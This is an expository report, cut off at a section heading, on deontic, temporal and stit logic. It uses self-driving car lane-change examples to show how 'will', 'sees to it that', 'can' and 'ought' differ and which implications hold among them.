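# What a self-driving car will do, sees to, can do and ought to do: four kinds of statement and why they are not equivalent

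## Four statements about one car, and a model for comparing them

Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with obligation, permission and prohibition. Two related branches are the logic of agency, which concerns what an agent brings about, and temporal logic, which concerns when things happen. Engineers have long used temporal logic to check machines. They write a requirement as a formula, build a mathematical model of the machine, and use a program to search the model for a run that breaks the requirement. All three branches matter for self-driving cars. Someone investigating a lane change wants to know where the car went, whether it brought the change about, whether it could have done otherwise, and whether it should have.

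Two researchers at Oregon State University, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, put the matter in four sentences:

- The car *will* eventually change lanes.
- The car *can* change lanes.
- The car *sees to it that* it changes lanes.
- The car *ought to* change lanes.

A car that will change lanes may do so only because it slides across on a slippery patch. A car that can change lanes may never do it. A car that sees to it that it changes lanes plays an active part in the change and ensures that it happens. A car that ought to change lanes may fail to, either by choice or because it can't. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas hold that there is "no a priori equivalence between any two of them". They want a logic whose operators express these differences, so that an engineer doesn't have to invent a new basic proposition for every new situation.

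Two statements can differ in meaning even though one follows from the other, so knowing that the four are not equivalent does not tell us which implications hold. To work that out, we need a model that gives each sentence an exact truth condition, because the English wording does not. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas explained the same four sentences differently in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) and in their paper a year later. "Will" expressed possibility in 2020 but necessity in 2021. In the first paper, "can" covered a car that is able to change lanes but has no choice in the matter, whereas in the second it covers a car that is able to change lanes but does not.

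### Why duty is not a kind of necessity

Temporal logic is one of the alethic logics, which deal with necessity and possibility. In an alethic logic, □p means that p holds in every accessible world, and p is possible if its negation is not necessary. What counts as a world depends on the application. In linear temporal logic, the best-known temporal logic in verification, the worlds are the present and future moments of a single run, so □p means "always p".

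The obvious translation of "the car should stay in its lane" into this language, □(the car is in its lane), fails because whatever is necessary is also true: □p → p is a law of these logics. If the box is read as "it is obligatory that", the law becomes "whatever the car has a duty to do, it does", and no car could ever break a duty. Shea-Blymyer (2021), in *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems*, makes the same point with a stop sign. If "the car should stop at the sign" means that the car stops in every accessible world, then there is no accessible world in which it drives on. Yet a car whose brakes have failed does drive on, and we say that the rule still applied and the car broke it.

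The difficulty gets worse when one asks what the car should do next. Many rules apply to people who have already broken another rule. Deontic logicians call these contrary-to-duty obligations. Shea-Blymyer cites a stock example about holiday cottages, in which there must be no fence, but if there is one, it must be white. Similarly, if a car should have stayed in its lane and did not, it should return to that lane. Such rules have the form "if p is obligatory and p is false, then …". With the box in place of "obligatory", the if-clause contradicts itself, and anything follows from a contradiction. The lane rule comes out true, but so does the same rule with "it should speed up" as its conclusion.

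Machines violate temporal requirements all the time, and engineers use the checking program to find the violations. This limits the argument. The program compares a formula with a model from outside, and it can report that the two do not match. But an engineer cannot use the box to state in a single formula that the car has a duty, that it has broken the duty, and what it should do now. A car that has to recover from its own mistakes needs statements of that form. The argument does not depend on counting the present moment as part of "always". If we leave out the present, the law □p → p fails, but an obligation would still entail that the car complies at every later moment.

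Shea-Blymyer and Abbas mention an attempt by Anderson and Kanger to save the reduction; Anderson's version needs an additional constant, which means roughly "a sanction is due". More commonly, logicians have given obligation its own operator, as the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright did in 1951. In the standard deontic logic that grew out of his work, it ought to be that p if p holds in every ideal world, meaning every world where all obligations are met. Our own world may not be ideal, so p can be both obligatory and false. This removes the unwanted law but leaves out whose duty p is and what that agent can do about it.

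For this reason Shea-Blymyer and Abbas adopt a richer system, dominance act utilitarianism, which the philosopher John Horty set out in *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001). It appeals to them because it can represent necessity, agency, ability and obligation in one model.

### Moments, histories and actions

The model begins with a picture of time as a tree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Branching Time* (2025), Saul Kripke sketched the idea in a letter to Arthur Prior in September 1958, and Prior, the founder of temporal logic, worked it out during the 1960s. Richmond Thomason gave it an influential formal treatment in 1970.

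A *moment* is a point in the tree at which the future is still open and an agent may have a choice. A *history* is one complete course of events, a path that runs through the tree without end. In symbols, the tree is a set of moments with an ordering <, read "earlier than". No moment is earlier than itself, and if m₁ < m₂ and m₂ < m₃, then m₁ < m₃. Branches fork only towards the future, so if two different moments are both earlier than a third, one of them is earlier than the other. A history is a set of moments that the ordering puts in a single line, to which no further moment can be added. H(m) is the set of all histories that pass through m.

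A moment in this sense is the whole world at an instant. Nuel Belnap, Michael Perloff and Ming Xu, who built the best-known theory of agency on such trees, conceded that the idea is Newtonian and ignores relativity, but this hardly matters at road speeds.

At a moment m, a car is driving in its lane on a road with patches of ice, and there is traffic in the next lane. Three actions are open to the car, and each leaves two histories possible.

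| Action | History | What happens | Does the car change lanes? | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | h1 | The car stays in its lane | No | 4 |
| Stay | h2 | The car slides on ice into the next lane | Yes | 1 |
| Merge if a gap opens | h3 | A gap opens and the car changes lanes | Yes | 10 |
| Merge if a gap opens | h4 | No gap opens and the car stays | No | 5 |
| Merge firmly | h5 | The car changes lanes smoothly | Yes | 3 |
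| Merge firmly | h6 | The car changes lanes and the follower brakes | Yes | 0 |

The values in the last column are for ordinary traffic, where pushing in counts against the car even if it goes well. We don't use them until we come to "ought".

In the model an *action* is the set of histories still possible once the agent has made its choice, rather than a movement such as a turn of the wheel. "Stay" is the set {h1, h2}, "merge if a gap opens" is {h3, h4}, and "merge firmly" is {h5, h6}. Every history through m belongs to exactly one action. By choosing "merge if a gap opens" the car rules out four histories and keeps two. It can't choose between those two, because an agent at a given moment chooses only among the sets, not among the histories within a set. Nor can a choice at m separate histories that divide only later, so two histories that run together for a while after m belong to the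 same action at m.

We judge statements at a moment m on a history h, written m/h, because some of them, though not all, depend on the history. Let C be the statement that the car is in the next lane at some later moment. C holds on h2, h3, h5 and h6, and logicians write this set of histories as |C|. The slide on h2 counts because C is about where the car ends up, however it gets there. Each truth condition below compares |C| with some other set of histories.

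Two of the comparisons need no agent. A statement is *settled* at a moment if it is true on every history through that moment, and *possible* if it is true on at least one. In symbols, C is settled at m if |C| = H(m), and possible if |C| is not empty. At m the lane change is possible but not settled, because the car stays in its lane on h1 and h4. Once the car has begun to merge firmly, only h5 and h6 remain, and the lane change is settled. So what is possible changes over time, and Prior thought that philosophers paid far too little attention to this. He advised asking "When was it possible?" whenever someone says that something could have happened.

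### Three readings of "will"

Suppose somebody says at m, "The car will change lanes." Whether this is true depends on how we understand "will", and the literature on branching time has three relevant interpretations.

We can evaluate the sentence along one history h. It is then true at m/h if the car changes lanes at some later moment of h, which makes it true on h2, h3, h5 and h6 and false on h1 and h4. Prior associated this view with the medieval philosopher William of Ockham, who held that statements about the open future are already true or false, though only God knows which. The difficulty is choosing the history, since six run through m and nothing the speaker does at m singles one out. Some logicians therefore mark one history in the model as the actual one, the "thin red line". Thomason proposed instead that a prediction is true if it holds on all histories through the moment of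 speech and false if it holds on none, which leaves our sentence without a truth value at m. John MacFarlane, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, makes truth depend also on the moment from which someone assesses the prediction. Our sentence is neither true nor false when assessed from m, but someone who looks back from h3 after the car has merged can say that it was true.

We can also read "will" as "will inevitably". Prior linked this reading with the American philosopher C. S. Peirce and preferred it himself. It makes the sentence true only if the lane change is settled, so the sentence is false at m. But "the car will keep to its lane" is also false at m, because the car leaves its lane on four of the six histories. Most people want to say that the car will either change lanes or not, even while the matter is open. The reading also removes the difference between what will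 happen and what is bound to happen. Most logicians now reject it for such reasons, although it still has defenders.

On the weakest reading, the statement is true if the car changes lanes on at least one history. English expresses this with "may" rather than "will". The reading belongs here because Prior's original future operator has this meaning when it is moved from a line to a tree with its definition unchanged, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* (1999) points out.

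Shea-Blymyer and Abbas present "the car will eventually change lanes" as a statement of necessity. But they explain the temporal operator "eventually" as "now or at some future moment along this trace", and a trace is one history. Such a statement can be true on h2 and false on h1, so it does not express necessity. Their 2020 label, possibility, is easier to understand. If the worlds are the moments of one run, "eventually p" means that p holds in some world, which is the technical form of a possibility statement. An open future is a different sense of possibility, which requires looking across histories.

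The language they use for temporal statements, CTL\*, can distinguish all three readings. It has a quantifier ∀ for "on every path" and a quantifier ∃ for "on some path", so the inevitable reading is ∀C, the weak reading is ∃C, and the plain future is just C. At m, ∀C is false, ∃C is true, and C depends on the history. CTL\* is the computer scientists' version of the Ockhamist logic. Its simpler relative CTL, which corresponds to the Peircean logic, requires a quantifier directly in front of every temporal operator, so an engineer who works in CTL cannot write the plain future. Shea-Blymyer later used three separate operators for "historically necessary", "historically possible" and "at a future moment on this history", which is better practice. In what follows, "will" expresses the plain future, which is true or false on a given history, and "settled" means necessary.

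### What the car sees to, and what it can do

On h2 the car changes lanes because of the ice. To distinguish this from a lane change that the car itself brings about, we need an operator that refers to the car's action. This operator is called *cstit*, short for "Chellas sees to it that", after the logician Brian Chellas, who introduced a forerunner. Logicians call the family of such systems stit logic.

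The car *sees to it* that C, at m on a history h, if its action on h guarantees C on every history that the action leaves open. If Choice(h) is the action at m to which h belongs, the condition is:

m/h ⊨ [car cstit: C] if and only if Choice(h) ⊆ |C|

On h5 and h6 the car merges firmly. That action is {h5, h6}, and both histories lie in |C|, so on each the car sees to it that it changes lanes. On h2 the action is {h1, h2}, and h1 does not lie in |C|. The car changes lanes on h2 without seeing to it, as we want.

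The result for h3 is less comfortable. There the car waits for a gap, finds one and steers into it. Anybody watching would say that the car changed lanes by its own doing. Yet its action was {h3, h4}, and on h4 no gap opens and the car stays where it is. So on h3 the car does not see to it that it changes lanes. What it does see to, on h3 and h4 alike, is that it changes lanes *if a gap opens*. The operator records a guarantee. It does not record effort or intention, nor a contribution that needed some luck to succeed. (A stricter relative, deliberately seeing to it or *dstit*, adds that the outcome must not have been settled anyway. At m this makes no difference, since the lane change is not settled there.)

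Ability follows from agency in one step. The car *can* change lanes if some action open to it would guarantee that it does:

m/h ⊨ ∃[car cstit: C] if and only if K ⊆ |C| for some action K open to the car at m

"Merge firmly" is such an action at m, so the car can change lanes. This is true on every history, including h1, where the car stays in its lane to the end. The definition therefore fits the 2021 explanation of "can" as an ability that the car may leave unused. It also fits the 2020 explanation, because if the lane change were settled, every action would guarantee it, and the car could change lanes in the defined sense without having a choice about it.

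Being able to change lanes requires more than a lane change being possible. A lane change is possible if it happens in at least one history, but the car is able to change lanes only if it has an action that leads to a lane change in every history where it takes that action. If "merge firmly" were removed from the tree, h2 and h3 would still contain lane changes, but no remaining action would guarantee one. People disagree about whether the English word "can" requires such a guarantee.

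### Values, and what the car ought to do

The model defines "ought" by ranking histories, using the values in the last column of the table. A *value* is a single number assigned to a whole history and shared by all agents. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020) called this a simplifying assumption, since it means that everybody on the road works towards a common goal. Only the order of the values matters, because the definitions compare them but never add or average them. If h3 had the value 1,000 instead of 10, the car would have exactly the same obligations. The model also doesn't use probabilities, so a slide on the ice counts the same whether it is likely or almost impossible.

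The ranking of histories yields a ranking of actions. One action is at least as good as another if every history it allows has at least the value of every history the other allows, so its worst case must be at least as good as the other's best case. If there are other agents, the action must pass this test separately for each combination of choices they might make. Decision theorists call this sure-thing reasoning. An action beats another if it is at least as good as the other, but the other is not at least as good as it. An *optimal action* is an available action that no other available action beats.

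In our tree the car is the only agent, because ice and gaps are matters of chance and not of somebody's choice. So there is just one comparison for each pair of actions:

- "Merge if a gap opens" has the values 5 and 10. Its worst case is better than the best case of "stay" (4) and the best case of "merge firmly" (3), so it beats both.
- "Stay" has the values 1 and 4, "merge firmly" 0 and 3. These ranges overlap, and neither action beats the other.

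The only optimal action at m is therefore "merge if a gap opens". Who counts as an agent can affect these comparisons. Suppose a second driver had two choices, one leading to h1, h3 or h5 and the other to h2, h4 or h6, depending on what our car does. We would then compare the actions within each group, and "stay" would beat "merge firmly" after all, by 4 to 3 in one group and 1 to 0 in the other. The optimal action would remain the same.

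Horty's *dominance ought* is now quick to define. The car ought to see to it that C if every optimal action guarantees C. With ⊙ for "ought" and Optimal for the set of optimal actions at m:

m/h ⊨ ⊙[car cstit: C] if and only if K ⊆ |C| for every K in Optimal

On our tree, "the car ought to change lanes" is false, because the optimal action is {h3, h4} and the car does not change lanes on h4. "The car ought to stay in its lane" is also false, because the car changes lanes on h3. But the car ought to see to it that it changes lanes if a gap opens. It also ought to see to it that the follower does not have to brake, since the follower brakes only on h6.

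In *Agency and Deontic Logic*, a review of Horty's book of the same title, Bartha (2002) gives a different version of the rule, in which an agent ought to see to something if every action that fails to guarantee it is beaten by one that does. The verdict is the same, because "merge if a gap opens" does not guarantee a lane change and no action beats it. The two versions agree as long as the agent has finitely many actions, which Shea-Blymyer and Abbas assume throughout. With an endless series of ever better actions, there might be no optimal one, and their version would then make everything obligatory.

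The dominance ought ranks the choices available to the car. The best single history in the tree is h3, on which the car changes lanes, but the car cannot choose h3 alone. It can only choose {h3, h4}, and the traffic then determines which of the two occurs. So the fact that the car changes lanes on the best history does not imply that it ought to change lanes.

Like "can", the dominance ought depends on the moment and not on the history, so the car has the same duties at m whatever it goes on to do. "The car ought to see to it that the follower does not have to brake" is true at m even on h6, where the car merges firmly and the follower brakes. That the car has this duty and that the follower brakes would have been contradictory when the box stood for duty, but under the dominance ought the two statements are consistent.

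## An icy merge: which statements imply which

In ordinary traffic the car at m has no duty to change lanes, so we can't yet use the tree to see what follows from such a duty. Suppose an ambulance is coming up behind the car and needs its lane. The six histories stay the same, but the values of h1 to h6 are now 0, 7, 8, 0, 10 and 9. The worst are h1 and h4, on which the car stays in its lane and blocks the ambulance. The follower has to brake on h6, but this lowers the history's value by only one point.

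"Merge firmly" now has the values 10 and 9. Its worst case is better than the best case of "merge if a gap opens" (8) and of "stay" (7), so it is the only optimal action. The car changes lanes on both histories of this action, so it ought to change lanes. But if h3 were worth 10, as it was in ordinary traffic, "merge firmly" would no longer beat "merge if a gap opens", because its worst case is only 9. Both actions would then be optimal, and "merge if a gap opens" does not guarantee a lane change. The car would therefore have no duty to make way, although waiting for a gap could still leave the ambulance stuck.

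We also need a tree on which the car lacks the ability to change lanes. Suppose its software forbids forced merges, so that "merge firmly" is removed and only h1 to h4 remain. Neither of the two remaining actions guarantees a lane change. With the ambulance's values, the car still has no duty to make way, or even to try for a gap, because the values of "stay" (0 and 7) and "merge if a gap opens" (0 and 8) overlap and neither action beats the other. Every history therefore belongs to an optimal action, so the only things the car ought to see to are those that are settled anyway.

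The table gives the truth values on the full tree, with "will" read as true on the history in question.

| History | Action | Will change lanes | Sees to it | Can | Ought, ordinary traffic | Ought, ambulance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | Stay | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| h2 | Stay | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| h3 | Merge if a gap opens | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| h4 | Merge if a gap opens | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
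| h5 | Merge firmly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| h6 | Merge firmly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Without the firm merge, the "will" and "sees to it" entries for h1 to h4 stay the same, but the "can" and "ought" entries become "no" under either set of values.

### Three implications hold and nine fail

Four statements allow twelve implications from one statement to another. An implication holds if no history on any tree makes its first statement true and its second one false. Only three pass this test, and the proofs are short:

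- **If the car sees to it that it changes lanes, it will change lanes.** A history h always belongs to the action that the car takes on it. If every history in that action lies in |C|, then so does h.
- **If the car sees to it that it changes lanes, it can.** The action it takes is one of the actions open to it, and that action guarantees the lane change.
- **If the car ought to change lanes, it can.** At least one action is optimal, since the car has finitely many. Every optimal action guarantees the lane change, so at least one open action does.

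The last proof depends on that finite number because, if no action were optimal, the car would have a duty to do everything, including what it cannot do. People dispute whether moral or legal duties end where ability ends, and a proof about one definition of "ought" does not settle the question.

We can refute each of the other nine implications with a single history. In the next table, the row gives the statement we start from and the column gives the statement we want to infer.

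| From ↓ to → | Will | Sees to it | Can | Ought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Will** | – | Fails: h2, ordinary traffic | Fails: h3, no firm merge | Fails: h2, ordinary traffic |
| **Sees to it** | Holds | – | Holds | Fails: h5, ordinary traffic |
| **Can** | Fails: h1, ordinary traffic | Fails: h1, ordinary traffic | – | Fails: h1, ordinary traffic |
| **Ought** | Fails: h1, ambulance | Fails: h2, ambulance | Holds | – |

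"Will" does not imply "can". Whatever happens is possible, but "can" requires an action that guarantees the outcome, and without the firm merge the car on h3 has none.

On h2 with the ambulance behind it, the car ought to change lanes, and it ends up in the next lane only because it slides. The ambulance gets through, but the car has not done what it ought to do, because its duty is to *see to it* that it changes lanes. A program that checked only the car's final position would pass h2, h3, h5 and h6, although the car does its duty only on h5 and h6.

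The four statements can be true or false in sixteen combinations, and the three valid implications rule out eight of them. If the car can't change lanes, it neither sees to it that it changes lanes nor ought to. Whether it will change lanes is still open, which leaves two combinations. If the car can change lanes, it may or may not be true that it ought to. In either case, the car may stay in its lane, change lanes without seeing to it, or see to it that it changes lanes, which gives six more combinations. Each of the eight occurs on one of our trees.

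| Will | Sees to it | Can | Ought | Instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No | h1, no firm merge |
| Yes | No | No | No | h2, no firm merge |
| No | No | Yes | No | h1, ordinary traffic |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | h2, ordinary traffic |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | h5, ordinary traffic |
| No | No | Yes | Yes | h1, ambulance |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | h2, ambulance |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | h5, ambulance |

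So Shea-Blymyer and Abbas are right that no two of the statements are equivalent, because in every pair at least one statement doesn't imply the other. Some implications do hold, however. "Ought" implies "can", so a log with an entry where "ought" is true and "can" is false doesn't follow these definitions.

### A road on which the outcome is settled

In all the earlier cases, whether the car would change lanes was not yet settled at m. Here the car is on a sheet of ice that slopes towards the next lane, so it will end up there whatever it does. Its two actions are to steer into the slide, which leads to history g1 with a value of 3, and to steer against it, which leads to history g2 with a value of 6 because the car arrives more slowly. The car changes lanes in both histories, so |C| contains both.

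Under the definitions used so far, all four statements are true on both histories. The car will change lanes. It sees to it that it changes lanes, because whichever action it takes leaves only histories on which it does. It can change lanes, because it has an action that guarantees this (in fact, two). It ought to change lanes, because the only optimal action, steering *against* the slide, guarantees this.

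This happens because each definition depends on whether certain actions lie wholly inside |C|. If C is settled, |C| is the set of all histories, so every action lies inside it and agents see to everything that is settled. The philosopher Paul McNamara's survey essay in *Deontic Logic* gives the examples that the sun will rise and that 2 + 2 = 4. Ruhr University Bochum's course notes, *Session 9*, give the example of rain. If it rains on every history, then a student sees to it that it rains, whatever she does. Likewise, the driver behind the sliding car also sees to it that the car slides into the next lane, and so does every other agent in the model. McNamara reports that few people who work on agency accept this.

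The result is worse for "ought". If a collision is settled, then the car ought to see to the collision. This duty can't misdirect the car, since every action fulfils it. Van Berkel and Lyon (2020), in *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic*, call such obligations vacuously satisfied and point out that the traditional deontic stit logic, developed by Horty, allows them. These obligations do harm when somebody reads the list of duties afterwards. An accident report would then say that the car was obliged to see to the collision and that it complied.

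### Deliberately seeing to it

Horty and Belnap (1995), in *The Deliberative Stit*, studied an operator that does not have this problem, and used it to discuss refraining, ability and obligation. This is the *dstit* mentioned earlier. The car deliberately sees to it that C if its action guarantees C and C is not settled:

m/h ⊨ [car dstit: C] if and only if Choice(h) ⊆ |C| and |C| ≠ H(m)

*The Logic of Action* (2009), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls the two halves the positive and the negative condition. On the icy slope the negative condition fails, so neither the car nor the driver behind deliberately sees to it that the car changes lanes. On our earlier trees the lane change was never settled at m, so dstit and cstit agree on every history.

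The negative condition could instead say that the car could have acted so as *not* to see to it that C. Ruhr University Bochum's notes show that this is equivalent. If C is false on some history, then the action containing that history does not guarantee C. Conversely, an action that does not guarantee C must contain a history on which C is false. So the negative condition already gives the car a real alternative, but only in the sense that it could have left the matter open, not that it could have prevented the lane change. At m the car deliberately sees to it on h5 that it changes lanes, although no action at m would have guaranteed that it stayed in its lane.

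With an operator □ for "settled", each version can be defined in terms of the other. The car deliberately sees to C if it sees to C in the cstit sense and C is not settled. It sees to C in the cstit sense if it deliberately sees to C or C is settled. An engineer who has cstit and □ can therefore leave out dstit without losing expressive power. However, the two operators permit different inferences.

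With cstit, the car also sees to anything that follows logically from what it sees to. If an action lies inside |A|, and |A| lies inside |B|, then the action lies inside |B|. Dstit lacks this property because |B| may be the set of all histories. Bochum's countermodel has two histories, each a separate action. A statement p is true on both, and q only on the first. On the first history, the agent deliberately sees to it that p and q are both true, but does not deliberately see to it that p, because p is settled. For example, let p be "the road is icy" and q "the car changes lanes". By merging firmly at m, the car deliberately sees to it that it changes lanes on an icy road, but not that the road is icy. With cstit, it would also see to it that the road is icy, so dstit's lack of this property is desirable in this example.

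It is less welcome in a proof of safety. Suppose an engineer has shown that a car deliberately sees to it that it hits neither the cyclist nor the van. She can't conclude that it deliberately sees to it that it doesn't hit the van, because the van may have been out of reach from the start. But if the car deliberately sees to A and deliberately sees to B, it does deliberately see to both together. Another equivalence in the Bochum notes helps with the difficulty. The car deliberately sees to "A and B" exactly if it sees to A and to B in the cstit sense and the combination isn't settled. The engineer can therefore prove the guarantees one by one with cstit, and test only once, at the end, whether the combined outcome was open.

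The contrast between cstit and dstit is sharpest for logical truths such as "the car changes lanes or it doesn't", which every agent always sees to under cstit and no agent ever sees to under dstit.

Whether dstit holds also depends on the moment of evaluation. Once the car on h5 has begun its firm merge, the lane change is settled, so the car no longer deliberately sees to it that it changes lanes, even while it is crossing the line. It does so only at m, when it makes its choice. An investigator who starts from the result may prefer an older operator of Belnap's, the achievement stit, which McNamara describes. It holds at the later moment, when the car is already in the next lane, if an earlier choice by the car guaranteed that it would be there by then, and if at the time of that choice it could still have ended up elsewhere. Both conditions are met on h5, so the achievement stit holds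 after the lane change, just as dstit holds at m.

McNamara also reports an objection to dstit that Dag Elgesem raised in 1997. If deliberately seeing to something requires that it could have been otherwise, then nothing inevitable can result from anyone's agency. Compatibilists, who believe that we can act freely even if everything is determined in advance, disagree. Their view has many defenders, and a logic of agency shouldn't rule it out by definition. A compatibilist will find neither dstit nor cstit useful for describing a deterministic world, where each moment has a single history. Under dstit nobody there sees to anything, while under cstit everybody sees to everything that happens.

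The objection has some force for cars, because a car runs a program. Suppose the program always issues the same command for the same input. If our tree contained only what the program will actually do, the car would have exactly one action at each moment, and whatever that action guaranteed would be settled. The car would then never deliberately see to anything, however much the ice and traffic might vary. So when we say that three actions are open to the car at m, we must mean actions its steering and brakes would allow, including those its program will never select. This is a reasonable modelling choice, but every dstit statement depends on it.

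On the icy slope, the car steers towards the next lane and reaches it on g1. On g2 it resists the slide but ends up in the next lane anyway. Most people would want to say that the car changed lanes by its own doing on g1 but not on g2. Neither operator draws this distinction. Under cstit the car sees to the lane change on both histories, and under dstit on neither. The model contains no intentions, as McNamara notes. One could introduce a finer outcome, "the car steers into the next lane", which is true only on g1. But then the engineer is again inventing a new basic proposition for a new situation, which Shea-Blymyer and Abbas hoped to avoid.

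### Repairing "can" and "ought"

Dstit alone removes only one of the three unwelcome results. The definitions of "can" and "ought" do not mention dstit, so under them the car on the icy slope still can and ought to change lanes.

Using dstit for "sees to it" while keeping the old definitions for the rest would be worse than changing nothing. On the slope, it would be true that the car will change lanes, can do so and ought to, but false that it sees to it. The same combination holds on h2 in the ambulance case, where the car neglected its duty and changed lanes only because it slid. The four statements would therefore not distinguish a car that had no influence on the outcome from one that failed to act.

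The remedy for "can" is to write ∃[car dstit: C], which requires that some open action guarantee the lane change and that the lane change not be settled. This formula is false on the slope. An agent that can do something in this sense can also refrain from it, a result that the Bochum notes prove and that some philosophers since Aristotle have wanted.

For "ought" we have to add the same negative condition, so that every optimal action guarantees C and C is not settled. This needs no new operator, because the language of Shea-Blymyer and Abbas allows one "sees to it" inside another:

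⊙[car cstit: [car dstit: C]]

In words, the car ought to see to it that it deliberately sees to it that it changes lanes. The formula is clumsy but has the right truth condition. An action guarantees "the car deliberately sees to C" if and only if it guarantees C and C is not settled. So the car no longer has a duty to slide into the next lane or to have an unavoidable collision. It still has no duty to *avoid* that collision, since no action guarantees avoiding it.

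Van Berkel and Lyon set out several stronger and weaker conditions of this kind, in a logic built without values so that each condition can be added separately. Their "violability" condition, ◇¬C, is the one we have just added (◇ means "possible"). A much stronger one is "control", ◇[car]C ∧ ◇[car]¬C, where [car] stands for "the car sees to it that". Under this condition, the car must be able to guarantee the outcome and also able to guarantee its opposite. This is too strong for the ambulance case. The car can guarantee that it changes lanes, but because of the ice it can't guarantee that it stays in its lane. "Stay" may end in the slide on h2, and "merge if a gap opens" may end in the merge on h3. The control condition would therefore remove the car's duty to make way for the ambulance. Violability keeps this duty while still removing the duties on the slope.

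The repaired "ought" has the same logical weakness as dstit, so a duty to bring about the whole does not imply a duty to bring about each part. With the ambulance behind it, the car ought to see to it that it changes lanes on an icy road, but the repair removes the duty to see to it that the road is icy. McNamara observes a similar loss in an older analysis, on which an agent ought to do something if it does so on all the best histories. That analysis obeys the principles of standard deontic logic when built on cstit but not when built on dstit. For a program that has to derive many duties from a few rules, it may be simplest to keep the plain dominance ought and filter out the settled outcomes at the end.

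### The car that tries and succeeds

None of these repairs changes the result on h3, where the car merges into a gap as planned but has not seen to the lane change, because the gap might not have opened. Dstit gives the same result, because it only adds a further condition to cstit.

McNamara gives a more disturbing case of the same kind, the "Windy Day Assassin". A man aims at his victim, intending to kill him, and pulls the trigger. The bullet hits and kills the victim. A random gust of wind could have blown the bullet off course, but none came. None of the assassin's choices guaranteed that the bullet would hit, so he did not see to it that it hit. McNamara remarks that this "smacks of getting away with murder", and he shows that the same result holds for cstit, dstit and the achievement stit.

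By the time the gap has opened and the car is about to take it, only h3 is left and the lane change is settled. The cstit statement is then true of the car only trivially, as it is of the driver behind, and the dstit statement is false. At m the car could still fail, and afterwards it can't, so at no moment on h3 does the car deliberately see to it that it changes lanes. To change this, we would have to redraw the tree and give the car a second choice once the gap is there, between taking it and letting it go. "Merge if a gap opens" would then be a plan for two moments instead of a single action at m. If the road is icy enough for the car to miss the gap, the same problem would recur at the second choice.

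Even the firm merge guarantees a lane change only because we drew the tree that way. If we add a history h7 to that action, on which the car begins to push in, loses its grip and ends up back in its own lane, then no action at m guarantees a lane change. The car still merges on h5 as smoothly as before, but it no longer sees to it that it changes lanes. It also can no longer change lanes, and even with the ambulance behind it, it no longer ought to. This is true even if the chance of h7 is one in a million, which is why some researchers replace the guarantee with a probability.

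On each of our trees, h2 and h3 have the same truth values for all four statements, so those values alone don't show whether the car merged into a gap or slid across on the ice. To separate the two cases, we need to consider a weaker outcome, "the car changes lanes *if a gap opens*". The car sees to that on h3 but not on h2, provided that a gap can also open on h1, where the car stays in its lane.

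## The lucky dart player and the two gaps: what "can" means

So far, this report has said that the car can change lanes if some action open to it guarantees the change. A simpler definition says that the car can change lanes if a lane change is possible. Such definitions are popular among logicians and linguists, who usually limit which possibilities count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) sets out two arguments that the philosopher Anthony Kenny gave against such definitions in the 1970s.

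In one argument, a hopeless darts player may hit the bull's-eye once in his life and be "unable to repeat the performance". He did it, so it was possible, but Kenny denies that the player had the ability. In the other argument, Kenny can pick out a card that is red or black from an ordinary pack, because every card is one or the other, but he can't pick out a red card on request, or a black one.

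Each argument attacks a law of the usual logics of possibility, where ◇ stands for "possible":

- *Success*, A → ◇A: whatever an agent does, it can do.
- *Distribution*, ◇(A ∨ B) → (◇A ∨ ◇B): an agent that can do A or B can do A, or it can do B.

Some modal logics do without Success, so ability could still be a kind of possibility if Success fails. Distribution is harder to give up, since one can prove it even in K, the weakest of the standard systems. If drawing a red or black card is possible, there is a possible world in which the agent draws one. The card in that world is either red or black, so either drawing red is possible or drawing black is. Kenny concluded that "ability is not any kind of possibility".

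### One van and two gaps

Suppose a van is driving alongside our car in the next lane. The car can stay in its lane, which leads to history k1, or it can indicate and move over. If it indicates, the van's driver will make room either by braking, so that the car merges ahead of him (k2), or by accelerating, so that the car merges behind him (k3).

Both merges are possible. But the action of moving over is the set {k2, k3}, which guarantees only that the car merges ahead of the van *or* behind it, and no action guarantees either one in particular. So the car can merge into one of the two gaps, but it can't merge into the front gap and can't merge into the rear gap. Distribution therefore fails, as Kenny wanted. Success also fails on this tree, because on k2 the car merges ahead of the van even though it wasn't able to.

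Neither law holds for the definition, because it combines two operators. In ∃[car cstit: A ∨ B], the ∃ still satisfies Distribution, but the guarantee inside it does not, because a car can guarantee "A or B" without guaranteeing A or guaranteeing B. A weaker form of Success still holds, since a car that *sees to* something can do it. The definition therefore matches Kenny's view of the dart player only because it implies that he did not see to it that he hit the bull's-eye.

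Mark Brown proposed this structure in *On the logic of ability* (1988) as a reply to Kenny. In an ordinary model of possibility, each world has access to other worlds one at a time. Brown linked each world to whole *clusters* of worlds, and counted "the agent can bring about A" as true if A holds in every world of at least one relevant cluster. "At least one" comes from possibility and "every" from necessity. So Kenny's conclusion was too sweeping. Ability may still be a matter of possible worlds, even though the plain ◇ does not express it. In stit logic, the clusters are the actions open to the agent at a moment. Bentzen (2009), in *Stit, Iit, and Deontic Logic for Action Types*, refers to the "Brown-Horty double modality analysis of ability".

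Coalition Logic, which Marc Pauly developed in the early 2000s, has the same structure. Its formula ⟨C⟩φ means that a group of agents C has a joint action that leads to φ whatever everybody else does. In *A Logic of Inability*, Wang (2026) shows that Distribution fails there, using an example in which one agent has only a single action and another agent determines which of two outcomes follows. Wang calls this coarse-grained control. An agent may also be able to ensure p and able to ensure q without being able to ensure both. For example, a car approaching an amber light may be able to stop before the line and able to clear the junction, but it can't do both. A list of a car's abilities therefore doesn't imply that the car can exercise them all together.

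### A manoeuvre that works, if only the car knew which

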